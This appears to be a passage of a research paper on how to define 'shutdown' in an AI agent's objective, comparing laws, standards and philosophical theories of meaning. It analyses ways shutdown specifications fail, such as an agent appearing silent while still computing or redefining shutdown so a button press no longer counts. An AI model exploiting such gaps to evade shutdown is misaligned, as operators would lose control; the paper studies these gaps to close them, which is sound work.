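Losing power does not guarantee a shutdown either. A system that runs in two data centres can lose power in one and continue in the other. Perez points out that a power cut stops only the equipment in one place, may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and does not undo the system's earlier effects. This suggests that the mains failure in the running example is a shutdown only because all the agent's processes run in one building.

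### The cessation clause

All three definitions that picked out event a contain the cessation clause, which is the most plausible of the four as a description of the event itself. It excludes event c, where the agent goes silent but continues to compute, but its terms "ends" and "the system" need explaining.

An operating system that runs several programs on one processor interrupts each of them many times a second so the others can run. An interrupted program does no computing, but nobody would say it has shut down. It is less clear whether a longer interruption counts as a shutdown. Many systems save checkpoints, records of their state that a new process can load to continue from the same point. Suppose the operators save a checkpoint, end every process and load the checkpoint a month later. The system seems to have been off for a month, but its computation has also resumed where it stopped.

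Hardly any event would count as a shutdown if the designer required that the computation never resume. Even the simplest case that Soares and colleagues describe, a single machine that saves its state to disk and turns off the power, allows for a restart. People often want to keep that option. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, when the government orders a stop.

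It may be better to separate a shutdown from a pause by who controls the restart. We could require that the system stay stopped until an operator restarts it. The operating system's brief interruptions would fail this requirement, as would a blackout after which the machines restart automatically, while the month on disk would pass. But the cessation clause would then depend on the word "operator", which until now was needed only in the intent clause.

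A definition has to settle whether "the system" includes its copies. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which the governor vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" as the cessation of operation of three things: the training of a covered model, the model itself if the developer controls it, and all derivatives that the developer controls. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, so if the developer ran ten copies, stopping nine would not have been a full shutdown.

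A stolen copy on someone else's computer would not have counted, because the developer did not control it. This limit makes sense in a legal duty, since a firm can hardly promise to stop a machine it cannot reach. It would be a bad limit in an agent's objective, because a copy outside the developer's control is one of the things a designer would most want to cover. In *Human Control*, S = 0 means that the AI system and any subagents have shut down, whether or not anyone controls those subagents. But that wording does not define "shut down", and a copy is not always a subagent, so a definition with this scope would still need the cessation clause and a rule about copies.

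Even one copy of an agent may consist of parts in several places. Typically, a program plans the work and uses tools, and it calls on a model that runs on another firm's servers. Perez identifies six sites where someone could halt such a system, and a halt at any of them can leave something running:

| Where the halt takes place | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| the model | new output | instructions it has already issued |
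| the interfaces to tools | access to a tool | the program, through other tools |
| the program's server | the program on that server | the model, for other users, and the program if someone starts it elsewhere |
| the model's servers | the model's answers | the program, with tool calls already issued |
| the processors | access to the chips | systems on chips already acquired, since export controls govern only acquisition |
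| the power supply | the equipment there | effects outside it |

Halting the program's server ends the system's computation if "the system" means the program and nobody starts it again. If "the system" means the model, the same halt ends little of its computation, because other people's programs still use the model. For a shutdown specification, the designer probably wants "the system" to mean the program together with the model calls that serve it. She can't just write "the computation ends" and expect the new world model to supply this boundary.

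The cessation clause is also satisfied by ordinary endings, such as a program exiting after its last instruction or crashing. But a strict version would exclude an AI system that stops all its work except for a small process that lets the operator restart it. Many people would say they have turned off a television on standby, even though a small circuit keeps running to wait for the remote control. The designer could treat the AI system's restart process as part of the building's equipment rather than part of the system, though again that means deciding where the system's boundary lies.

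### The rival clause: the system stops acting

People want to be able to shut a system down mainly because of what it might do if it continued. This suggests replacing the cessation clause with an inaction clause: the event causes the system to stop acting on the world.

The inaction clause is the only one that concerns an effect of the event. Of the other four, the button and intent clauses are about what leads to the event, and the power and cessation clauses are about what happens during it. The inaction clause also fits the machinery standard, in which all three categories end the machine's movement.

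However, it fails as a replacement for the cessation clause in the running example. All three events fit it, including event c, in which the agent merely goes silent. If it replaces the cessation clause in the definition made of the button and cessation clauses, both a and c fit that definition, so the term names nothing under Lewis's rules. The other two definitions that had succeeded fail in the same way.

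Silence is also hard to establish. *Human Control* describes a chatbot that could respond to a shutdown request by opening a new chat window and continuing there. Someone watching only the old window would think it had stopped. Even if an agent has closed every channel, its operators need to know that it will stay silent, and the best evidence for this is usually that its computation has ended.

A system's actions can also continue after it stops computing. Suppose an agent places a hundred orders with a supplier, and the scheduler then ends all the agent's processes. The supplier still ships the goods. Perez summarizes such cases as "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." If "acting on the world" includes these later effects, event a does not satisfy the inaction clause while any orders remain open. If it includes only new outputs, event a satisfies the clause, but the deliveries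 that might worry the operators don't count.

"Acting" therefore needs its own definition. Even a silent process affects the world by using electricity and warming the room, but presumably this is not the sort of effect that matters. A designer might limit the clause to messages and commands that leave the system through its network connections and motors. This is workable for today's machines, but it ties the clause to a particular list of channels, and a new world model could include channels missing from that list.

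The two clauses work better together. The designer could require that the system's computation end and that, as a result, the system issue no further outputs. In the example, events a and b fit this combined clause and event c does not, as with the cessation clause alone. The combined clause also usefully excludes a case where some processes end while a copy of the system keeps acting elsewhere. Its disadvantage is that it leaves the boundaries of both "the system" and "acting" unclear.

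### What official wordings treat as a shutdown

Perez compared forty legal instruments, technical standards and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at a system in operation. The other four call for steps such as suspending a service, stopping a flow of information or revoking a licence, after which the system itself can keep running. These rules treat stopping as closer to inaction than to cessation. But this is weak evidence about the concept of shutdown, since regulators may have targeted services simply because they can identify the firms that provide them and give those firms orders.

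The AI Act leaves open whether a halt must end a system's computation or only its activity. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The word "halt" could cover a system that is still computing, much as a train can halt with its engine running. Article 14(4)(d) deals separately with ignoring, overriding or reversing a system's output, which suggests that a halt is more than keeping the output from having any effect. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, interprets the rule in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. "Deactivating" is closer to ending computation, though the guide doesn't define it.

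None of the four clauses mentions a "safe state", which is a more distinctive part of the EU's wording. Perez notes that the Act does not define the term, and argues that whether an agentic system has reached a safe state depends on which site someone stopped and what they preserved. An unsafe shutdown still seems to be a shutdown, just as an emergency landing that damages the aircraft is still a landing. Safety therefore fits better in a rule about how the agent should shut down than in a fifth clause defining the event.

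South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to the combined clause. In the English translation that Perez reproduces, "emergency shutdown" means shutting down both the operation of the technology and the provision of its services to the outside. The head of a central government agency can request one when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The wording dates from 2020, and South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not add a power to stop a running system.

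Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Authorities can also require a suspension. A temporary suspension implies that the system may resume, so this law, like the AI Kill Switch Act's rule about preserving weights, counts against defining a stop as permanent. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it. Like the other service rules, they do not require the underlying computation to end.

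As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The bill put this requirement under the heading "shutdown" and referred in the next sentence to "enacting a full shutdown", although the AI could have gone on computing as long as it no longer controlled the infrastructure. This is the clearest official example of shutdown in the sense of inaction, but it is narrower than the inaction clause because the system could have continued to act elsewhere. The enacted law does not contain the requirement, though Montana is sometimes mentioned as a state that requires AI systems to have a shutdown capability.

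The Montana Legislature then replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only such a policy. Later descriptions blur the original meaning. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports the amendment correctly but describes the dropped duty as a full shutdown of the AI system. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the enacted bill as requiring shutdowns of "AI controlled critical infrastructure", which would mean turning off the power station or waterworks rather than the AI. People evidently use the word loosely, even about a single bill, so a designer can't simply copy common usage.

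The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, treats shutdown as one of several measures. Perez lists the capabilities that developers would have to maintain: stopping inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), terminating access, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting a system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) shortens this to the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down. Writing in support of the bill, Lieu describes shutdown as a last resort.

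The bill lists terminating access separately from shutdown, which would be unnecessary if terminating access were already a shutdown. This counts against defining shutdown by inaction alone. More surprisingly, the bill also lists stopping inference separately, which suggests that its sponsors understand a shutdown to involve more than the end of the model's output. The news report interprets the bill as requiring that systems be able to lose power, but the list does not include this. According to Perez, neither the bill's measures nor the instruments already in force cover the power supply.

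### Clauses that someone can measure

An experimenter can choose from fewer clauses than a legislator, because a test needs a recordable result. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, is subtitled "Turning Any Trajectory into a Shutdown Evaluation". A trajectory is a step-by-step record of what an agent does. A test that relies on such a record can use a clause only if the record shows whether the clause is true.

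The button clause is fairly easy to test, since an experimenter can check a log for when the command arrived, then run the system again without the command to see whether it would have stopped anyway. The power and cessation clauses are also easy to check on one machine, with a meter and a list of running processes. Both are harder to check when a system runs on several firms' servers, because no single list covers them all. For the inaction clause, the experimenter has to decide how long to watch and which channels to monitor, because a system that sends nothing for a minute may have stopped or may be waiting.

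Intent is different because no instrument records it. An experimenter can stipulate it, for instance by stating in the instructions that the operator wants the system to stop. The test then shows how the system behaves when the intention is plain, but not how well the system recognises an accidental or coerced press. Carey and Everitt give a related reason for defining their form of corrigibility by behaviour. They say this definition is easier to test than one based on the agent's intentions because it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. An operator's intentions are no easier to inspect.

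This convenience is a poor reason to choose a defining clause. A test on a single machine may record a shutdown whenever a particular process ends, which works as long as the system consists of that process. But the end of the process is a symptom of shutdown, like the fan going quiet on a desktop computer. If a designer copied the test's criterion into an agent's objective, it would no longer serve the operators' purpose once the agent ran in more than one place.

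The table compares the wordings. "Yes" means a source makes the clause part of a shutdown or stop, or part of the model's trigger for one. A dash means it does not.

| Source | Button | Power | Intent | Cessation | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley's model, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | yes | – | – | unclear: "deactivate" | – |
| *Human Control* | a request, separate from the shutdown | – | – | unclear, but includes subagents | – |
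| *The Off-Switch Game* | human's choice to switch off | – | choice is evidence of what the human wants | – | – |
| IEC 60204-1, in Schneider Electric's wording | – | categories 0 and 1, for actuators | – | – | yes, for movement |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e), from the European Commission | yes, or a similar procedure | – | an assigned person decides | unclear: "halt" | unclear: "halt" |
| SB 1047, from the California Legislature | – | – | – | yes, for copies the developer controls | – |
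| Bill as introduced in the Montana Legislature | – | – | – | – | yes, for control of infrastructure |
| Law in force, in the Montana Code Annotated | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown, in Perez | – | – | – | yes | yes, for external services |
| AI Kill Switch Act, in Perez | – | – | – | stopping inference is a separate measure | terminating access is a separate measure |
| News report of that bill, in Nextgov | – | yes | – | – | – |

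## Why might a change anywhere in the theory change what "shutdown" means?

The clauses for shutdown use words such as "the system" and "the operator", which also need explaining. The obvious way to explain them is with further claims, some of which mention shutdown again. If all these claims help fix what "shutdown" means, it is hard to find a claim in the theory that doesn't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), meaning holism is the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. An agent that learns is always revising some part of its world model, so if holism is true, "shutdown" will rarely mean the same thing to the agent for long.

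### The argument for holism

The argument is about a term's inferential links, which are the steps in reasoning that the term takes part in. One such link leads from "Rover is a dog" to "Rover is an animal". Another might lead from "the agent has shut down" to "the agent is sending nothing". The philosophers Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), set out the argument roughly as follows:

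1. Some of a term's inferential links help to fix its meaning.
2. No principled line separates those links from the rest.
3. So all of the term's inferential links help to fix its meaning.

Step 1 is attractive because someone who would never infer that a dog is an animal hardly seems to know what "dog" means. Anyone who writes a causal-role definition accepts something like Step 1, since the defining clauses are links like the one between "dog" and "animal".

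Step 2 goes back to W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Philosophers had commonly divided true sentences into analytic ones, which are true solely because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. The analytic sentences would supply the links that fix meaning. Quine argued that the division has no principled basis. He wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", because experience tests our claims together. Block's *Holism* (1998) explains that a result supports a claim only in combination with many other assumptions, and that when a prediction fails we can challenge any of them.

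Suppose an engineer believes that a shutdown always cuts the power. Someone presses the shutdown button, but her meter shows that the racks still have power. She could conclude that the meter is broken, that the agent has not shut down, or that a shutdown sometimes leaves the power on. If she draws the last conclusion, we could describe her as correcting a false belief about shutdowns or as changing what she means by the word. Quine sees no clear difference between the two.

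Atomists reject step 1. They hold that each word gets its meaning independently of all the others, usually through a causal connection with things in the world. For example, "dog" might mean dog because dogs cause people to say it. An atomist might attach "shutdown" directly to the event, perhaps by showing the agent examples, without listing any claims. The main difficulty for atomists is explaining mistakes. If a fox at dusk also causes people to say "dog", they must explain why the word doesn't mean "dog or fox at dusk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that atomists have not agreed on an answer. A similar problem would arise for an agent that learned "shutdown" from examples on a desktop computer. In every example the power goes off and the computation ends, so the word could mean either.

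Molecularists accept step 1 but reject step 2. They hold that a small group of links fixes a word's meaning, as when the meaning of "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Michael Devitt defends a view of this kind. A shutdown definition with four clauses is also molecularist, so its designer has to explain why it includes these four and not other true claims.

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 does not follow. Block points out that no principled line separates bald people from other people, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore also call the inference a slippery slope. Block still thinks the argument raises a difficulty, because a molecularist who cannot appeal to analytic truths needs another way to choose the links that fix meaning.

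A designer is in a better position than a philosopher of language, because she can stipulate which claims define "shutdown". Her choice may be somewhat arbitrary, but it gives the agent a definite list. But if Quine is right, she can't justify the list by appealing to the meaning of the word. The conflicting wordings in laws and standards suggest that she would have struggled to do so anyway.

### What would follow if holism were true

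Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, illustrates the usual complaint against holism with two people, only one of whom infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake". If every inference counts toward meaning, they mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". The first person accepts the sentence "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and the second rejects it, but the sentence means something different to each, so they do not really disagree. The same reasoning applies to one person before and after a change of mind.

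Fodor and Lepore list several such consequences of holism: no two people ever share a belief, nobody can translate between languages, and nobody can change their mind. They call these doctrines outlandish, but say that anyone who holds a role-based theory of meaning may have to accept them.

Holism about "shutdown" would mean giving up, among other things, the ordinary idea of correcting the agent. Suppose the agent believes that going silent is a shutdown, and the operator tells it that this is wrong. On the holist's view, they meant different things by "shutdown". If the agent accepts what she says, it starts using the word in a new sense and does not learn that its old belief was false. An earlier instruction never to block a shutdown used the old sense, so it is unclear whether the instruction still applies.

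Holism would also make it hard to generalise from tests. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block reports an objection from Fodor and Lepore's *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). We would like psychology to contain laws such as "the belief that one is in immediate danger causes release of adrenalin". But if holism is true, no two people have exactly the same belief about danger, so the law has no shared belief to describe. Likewise, if testers find that an agent leaves the button alone when it expects a shutdown, they can apply this result to next month's version only if that version can have the same expectation.

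These consequences follow only from a strong form of holism. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, quotes a definition from Fodor and Lepore's book on which properties are holistic if, when anything has them, "lots of other things must have them too". Being a letter is a bit like this, since a symbol counts as a letter only if it belongs to a system of letters. But a word could require many other meaningful words without its meaning depending on the meaning of each one. Ludwig argues that the alarming consequences require each meaning to depend on every other, and he doubts that anyone has seriously held such a view. He also argues that the corresponding view about thoughts is self-contradictory.

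Many holists reply that people can communicate well enough with similar meanings, or that a word can keep its referent while its meaning shifts. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge that others might accept the consequences, so they rest their main case on a feature of language.

### The argument from compositionality

A language is compositional if the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and the way the phrase combines them. Compositionality would explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

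Fodor and Lepore argue that the inferential role of a phrase is not always determined by the roles of its words. Someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that cows or brown things in general are. The link from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the phrase's role, but it doesn't seem to come from the role of "brown" or "cow". If meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, then meanings are not inferential roles.

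A defender of role-based meaning could say that only analytic links determine meaning, such as the link from "brown cow" to "animal", which holds because of what "cow" means. But this requires the analytic–synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims: meaning is inferential role, language is compositional, and there is no analytic–synthetic distinction. They refuse to give up compositionality, and they leave open which of the other two claims to drop.

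Either choice would also defeat the argument for holism, because step 2 is false if we bring back the analytic–synthetic distinction, and step 1 is false if we give up role-based meaning. So Fodor and Lepore are not defending holism, though people who worry about it often cite them.

Block replies that inferential roles are compositional if we include enough in them. Suppose "snake" is linked to "dangerous if rattling". The role of "rattling snake" then follows from the roles of its two words. Fodor and Lepore could object that "dangerous if rattling" isn't part of what "snake" means, but that assumes holism is false, since a holist thinks every link is part of the meaning. Block's reply seems right, though it preserves compositionality by including everything a speaker believes about snakes in the meaning of "snake". That would not help a designer who wants "shutdown" to keep its meaning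 when the theory changes.

The compositionality argument matters less for a definition like Lewis's. Lewis uses the clauses to find out what a term names, and the meaning of a longer phrase can then depend on what its words name. For example, once the agent has worked out that "the shutdown event" names event a, in which the scheduler ends all its processes, it can interpret "prevent the shutdown event" without consulting everything it believes about preventing shutdowns.

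### Four terms that stand or fall together

Fodor and Lepore don't mention Lewis or Ramsey sentences in their paper, but their worry can be applied to his method. This application needs fewer assumptions than their argument, because when one theory defines several new terms together, the method itself makes the terms depend on one another, whether or not holism is true of English.

Scientists often introduce terms in this way. Block notes that students of physics do not learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" from separate definitions in familiar words, because there are no such definitions. They learn the terms together, and Block says that circles of terms like this motivate Lewis's method. A designer who finds that "shutdown", "operator", "system" and "computation" all need explaining may likewise decide to introduce them as four new terms in one theory. Her theory, T, might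 contain these clauses:

1. The operator's press of the designated button causes the shutdown event.
2. The computation begins when the operator starts the system.
3. The system consists of the processes that carry out the computation.
4. The computation ends in the shutdown event.
5. Until the computation ends, the system's processors are never idle.

Lewis's method then defines each term by its place in the only list of four things that fits T:

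- the shutdown event = the first item in that list;
- the operator = the second item in that list;
- the system = the third item in that list;
- the computation = the fourth item in that list.

Clause 5 turns out to be wrong, because the agent's processors are often idle while it waits for an answer from a model on another firm's servers. The designer corrects the clause to read "Until the computation ends, the system's processors are idle only while they wait for data". This changes the theory slightly, from T to T′. All four definitions refer to T, so she has to replace it with T′ in each. Even the definition of "the operator" changes, though clause 5 does not mention the operator.

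This changes the meaning, not just the wording. For Lewis, a term's sense consists of what it names in each possible world. In a world where the processors sometimes wait, the new definition of "the operator" can name the person at the console, but the old definition names nobody because no list there fits T.

Suppose the agent has waited for several answers before the operator presses the button. If "the computation" is the whole job, clause 5 is false, because the processors were idle during the waits. If it is the first stretch of work without a wait, clause 5 is true, but that stretch ended because the agent had to wait, not because of a press. If it is the last stretch, the press may have ended it, but the operator did not start the system at the beginning of that stretch. No list fits all five clauses, so on Lewis's rules none of the four terms names anything.

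Lewis accepts this result for terms that a theory defines jointly. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he writes that terms for mental states "stand or fall together", and that if common-sense psychology fails, none of them names anything. In his example, the theory includes the claim that people never, without exception, believe they are in pain unless they are. Suppose someone is then in the state that usually plays the role of this belief, but not in the state that usually plays the role of pain. Lewis says that this person is no longer in any mental state at all, because nothing about them fits the theory any more. They therefore don't have a false belief that they are in pain. He neither endorses nor rejects the assumptions behind the example.

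The designer's theory has a similarly odd result. Its definitions imply that there is no operator, even though she is still sitting at her console. This could defeat a safeguard such as telling the agent to consult the operator whenever it can't find a shutdown event. If T defines "the operator", this instruction fails whenever T does, which is when the agent needs it. It would be safer to write the instruction in old terms, for example by giving the agent an address to message.

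Lewis's allowance for near-realizers may not help here. The whole job fits every clause except clause 5, and the first stretch of work fits every clause except clause 1, since no press ended it. If nearness means the number of clauses satisfied, the two candidates tie, and Lewis's rule for ties again leaves the terms without referents. The designer would need a reason to treat a mistake about idle processors as smaller than a mistake about the button. Most people would agree that it is smaller, but the theory doesn't rank the two mistakes.

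The four new terms depend on one another in the strong way that Ludwig describes, but this mutual dependence does not extend to old terms such as "button" and "processor", whose meanings Lewis's method takes as fixed. A thorough holist would deny that any word's meaning can be fixed in this way.

### Shifted meaning and lost reference

A revision to the theory can do harm by changing the meaning of "the shutdown event", or by leaving the meaning alone but showing that nothing fits it. The designer can influence which happens, because it depends on whether the definition changes along with the theory.

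In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis considers a policy of always defining a scientific term by the version of the theory that scientists currently accept. The term's meaning then changes with every revision. Lewis finds these changes very peculiar, because they would happen all the time without anybody noticing and without disrupting communication. Two physicists who disagreed slightly about the value of a constant would mean different things by their terms. Ignoring very small changes of meaning doesn't help, because enough of them could add up to a large one.

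Alternatively, we could keep the original definition. But once we correct the theory even slightly, we no longer believe that anything fits the original version exactly. Lewis therefore thinks this policy works only if the terms can name near-realizers, which fit the theory closely but not exactly. He doesn't choose between the two policies. He hopes the right answer is somewhere in between, but admits he doesn't know what it would look like.

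In the data-centre example, the harm comes from "the shutdown event" losing its referent, while a change in its meaning is harmless. Dropping the power clause from the four-clause definition changes the term's meaning, but the term then names event a, as the designer wanted. If the definition keeps the clause and allows no near fits, the term names nothing, even though its meaning is unchanged.

Shifts in meaning can be harmful because the agent itself revises the theory. Suppose the operators have always sent a warning ten minutes before they press the button. The agent comes to believe that every shutdown follows a warning, and this belief becomes part of the definition. One day the operators press the button without a warning. By the agent's current definition, this does not cause a shutdown, so the agent keeps its normal objective. The operators cannot object that the agent's belief is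 false, because every shutdown now follows a warning by definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of this problem. If all of a speaker's beliefs help to fix what the speaker means, holists seem committed to treating all of those beliefs as true. On Lewis's rules, the agent's beliefs about shutdown could still fail, but only if nothing fit them all, and then the term would be empty. If something did fit them all, they would be true. So the agent could never have a shutdown event in its model and be wrong about it. We usually want to allow for this kind of mistake, and a definition can do so only if it leaves out some of the agent's beliefs.

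### How quickly a long definition fails

If the designer keeps the original definition, she can estimate how likely it is to lose its referent. Suppose each clause has a 0.95 probability of surviving an ontological change, meaning that it is still true of the intended event in the new world model. If the clauses survive or fail independently, all n survive with probability 0.95ⁿ, and a definition that allows no near fits keeps its referent only if they all do. The table also gives results for a clause survival probability of 0.99.

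| Number of clauses | All survive, at 0.95 each | All survive, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

The figure of 0.95 is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A long list can be likely to contain a false clause even when each clause is very secure. Block mentions that the same is true of belief, since we can be confident of each statement in a long list and still doubt that they are all true. If each clause has a 0.95 probability of surviving, a definition with fourteen or more clauses is more likely than not to fail. For a definition of 100 clauses to have a 90% chance of surviving, each clause would need a probability of about 0.999.

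The holist's conclusion would therefore be a serious problem for a definition that requires every clause to be true. An agent's world model could easily contain a thousand claims that bear on shutdown. If all of them were defining clauses, and each independently had a 0.999 probability of being true, the definition would have only about a 37% chance of keeping its referent.

Short definitions face a similar problem if the agent changes its world model several times. If each of four clauses has an independent 5% chance of failing at every change, the chance that all four survive five changes is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, the same as for twenty clauses and one change.

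These figures are probably too pessimistic because they assume that clauses fail independently, whereas clauses in the same theory tend to share words. If a new world model no longer contained processors, for instance, every clause about processors would fail at once. If all the clauses always failed together, the probability of survival would stay at 0.95 however many there were. Adding a clause therefore lowers that probability only if the clause can fail while the others still hold, as the power clause did when the agent moved to the data centre.

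## Does a change of meaning matter if the same event is picked out?

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis left open whether to define a scientific term by the current theory or by the original one. A designer faces the same choice when defining "the shutdown event". A self-updating definition consists of whatever the agent currently believes about shutdowns. A frozen definition keeps the clauses the designer wrote at the start, so it survives even a slight correction to the theory only if it accepts near-realizers, which are events that nearly satisfy those clauses.

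A change of meaning can be harmless for a while. In the data-centre example, three of the fifteen possible definitions pick out event a, in which the scheduler ends all the agent's processes. These three differ in meaning, but the agent searches for the shutdown event only when it adopts a new model, so it acts the same way under all three until the next search, when the differences can matter.

### Both designs after a fault

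Suppose a fault later cuts the link between the button and the scheduler. A press still stops the agent's outputs (event c), but it no longer makes the scheduler end the agent's processes. The operators haven't noticed and still intend a press to do both. Event a therefore still fits the intent and cessation clauses, but no longer fits the button clause. The mains failure (event b) still fits the power and cessation clauses, and event c fits the button and intent clauses. The agent discovers the fault, revises its model and searches again.

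| Frozen definition | Names before the fault | Names after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| button and cessation | a | nothing |
| intent and cessation | a | a |
| button, intent and cessation | a | nothing |
| button and intent | nothing (a and c fit) | c |
| all four, allowing near-realizers | a | nothing (three-way tie) |

The three definitions that agreed on event *a* no longer agree. When the definition uses all four clauses, each event now fits two of them, so under Lewis's rule for ties the term names nothing.

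A self-updating definition gives a different result. When the agent moved to the data centre, it stopped believing that shutdowns cut the power, so its definition lost the power clause and named a. After the fault, nothing fits the three remaining clauses. The term will still name a if the agent gives up the belief that a press causes a shutdown, but it will name c if the agent instead gives up the belief that a shutdown ends its computation. Both revisions lead to the same predictions, so an agent that revises its beliefs only to predict better has no reason to choose the one that keeps a.

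If the self-updating definition settles on c, its meaning has shifted harmfully. It has exactly one realizer and all the agent's beliefs about shutdowns are true, but the agent now treats going silent as a complete shutdown. The frozen four-clause definition no longer refers to anything, which is usually the better failure if the program reports the empty term and waits for instructions. But freezing doesn't guarantee a safe result. The definition made of the button and intent clauses picked out no event before the fault and picks out the wrong one after it.

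Lewis mentions other problems with using the current theory to define terms, and two of them also arise here. One is how to define the terms of a theory that nobody accepts any more. Operators would face this problem whenever they read an old log, because "shutdown prevented" in last year's entry would have last year's meaning. The other is what a term means while we suspend judgement between two versions of a theory. An agent that maximises expected utility is often in this position, since it spreads its probability over several models. If its definition follows whichever model is most probable, a few observations could switch the term's meaning from one event to another and back again.

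Freezing has its own drawback, because people can lose track of what their words mean. Lewis remarks that although the working physicist is the expert on electrons, the historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron". If everyone had forgotten the history, we could all be wrong about what a common word means. This matters less for a shutdown specification, because an engineer can look up the original document.

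A designer could implement the intermediate position Lewis hoped for by letting the definition change only when the operators approve a revision. After the fault, the agent would report that nothing fits the definition and describe both revisions. The operators would presumably choose the one that names a, and repair the link. But they would need to understand the agent's new model well enough to tell a from c.

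### Using a term after giving up its theory

A frozen definition requires the agent to keep using a term whose defining theory it no longer believes. In the 1960s and 1970s, many philosophers thought that a change in a scientific theory always changed the meaning of its terms. Papineau traces this view to the idea that a term's meaning consists of a speaker's dispositions to apply it in response to sensory evidence. A new theory changes those dispositions, so it would also change the meaning.

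Papineau replies that a definition of Lewis's kind doesn't require anyone to believe the theory. A chemist can accept the definition of "phlogiston" while believing that nothing fits it. Her change of belief is the only reason she no longer says that a flame went out because the air was saturated with phlogiston. She needs the old meaning to say that there is no phlogiston. Papineau allows that words sometimes change their meaning, but argues that a change of belief doesn't force them to.

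This argument removes one objection to freezing. The agent can stop believing that shutdowns cut the power and still use the four-clause definition in its original sense, so an old instruction never to block a shutdown keeps its meaning. When the agent reports that its model contains no shutdown event, the operators can take the report literally.

However, the argument shows only that the meaning is preserved. Papineau acknowledges that someone who rejects part of a theory can't use its terms for positive claims that deny that part. He regards this as an inconvenience, because scientists can define a new term by the corrected theory or describe the thing directly. The problem is more serious for an agent whose utility function refers to "the shutdown event", because a new term has no effect on that function until someone rewrites it. Freezing therefore still depends on near-realizers to keep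 a referent, and they supplied one for the four-clause definition when the agent moved to the data centre but not after the fault.

It would help to know in advance how far a frozen definition can be trusted. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, discusses the corresponding problem in physics of how to tell whether a term refers while its theory is still in use. He proposes checking whether we can specify the supposed referent within the limited domain where the theory is empirically accurate. The desktop model is accurate for a single machine with one power supply. If the designer recorded this domain in the specification, the agent's move to a data centre would be a reason to review the definition, even before any clause had failed.

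### When one event becomes two

Sometimes a new theory contains two things that an old term could reasonably refer to. In Newton's physics, a body has one mass. In relativity, it has a rest mass, or proper mass, which is the same at every speed, and a relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by only about half a percent, so Newtonians had little reason to ask which one they meant by "mass".

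Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as being that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially refers to both quantities and does not determinately refer to either. Partial reference, also known as partial denotation, is an alternative to both Lewis's and Carnap's treatments of a term with several realizers.

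"Shutdown" divides in a similar way. On the desktop computer, the agent's processes ended and it stopped acting in a single event. In the data centre, before the fault, these are separate events, a and c, and both fit the definition made of the button and intent clauses. If "the shutdown event" partially denotes both, we can count a statement as true if it is true of both events, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false:

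| Statement | If the term names a | If the term names c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press causes the shutdown event | true | true | true |
| The shutdown event cuts the power | false | false | false |
| The shutdown event ends the computation | true | false | neither |

This preserves some of what Lewis's rules would lose, since on his rules a press wouldn't cause the shutdown event at all. It is also enough for part of the utility-indifference design. A press causes both a and c, so observing a press indicates that the shutdown event is under way on either reading, and the agent switches to U_S, the utility function that rewards shutting down. The difficulty comes after the switch, when U_S has to assign a number to the outcome where the agent goes silent but its processes keep running, which counts as shutting down on one reading but not on the other.

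A cautious designer could count a shutdown as complete only when both events have happened, and treat blocking either one as blocking the shutdown. Her completion rule would resemble the combined clause, which requires the computation to end and the outputs to stop as a result.

Papineau also uses the example of mass. He says that both quantities fit the Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter, and that we need further criteria to single one out. In his view, an imprecise definition usually does no harm, but we should refine it when a discovery shows that it leaves open what the term refers to.

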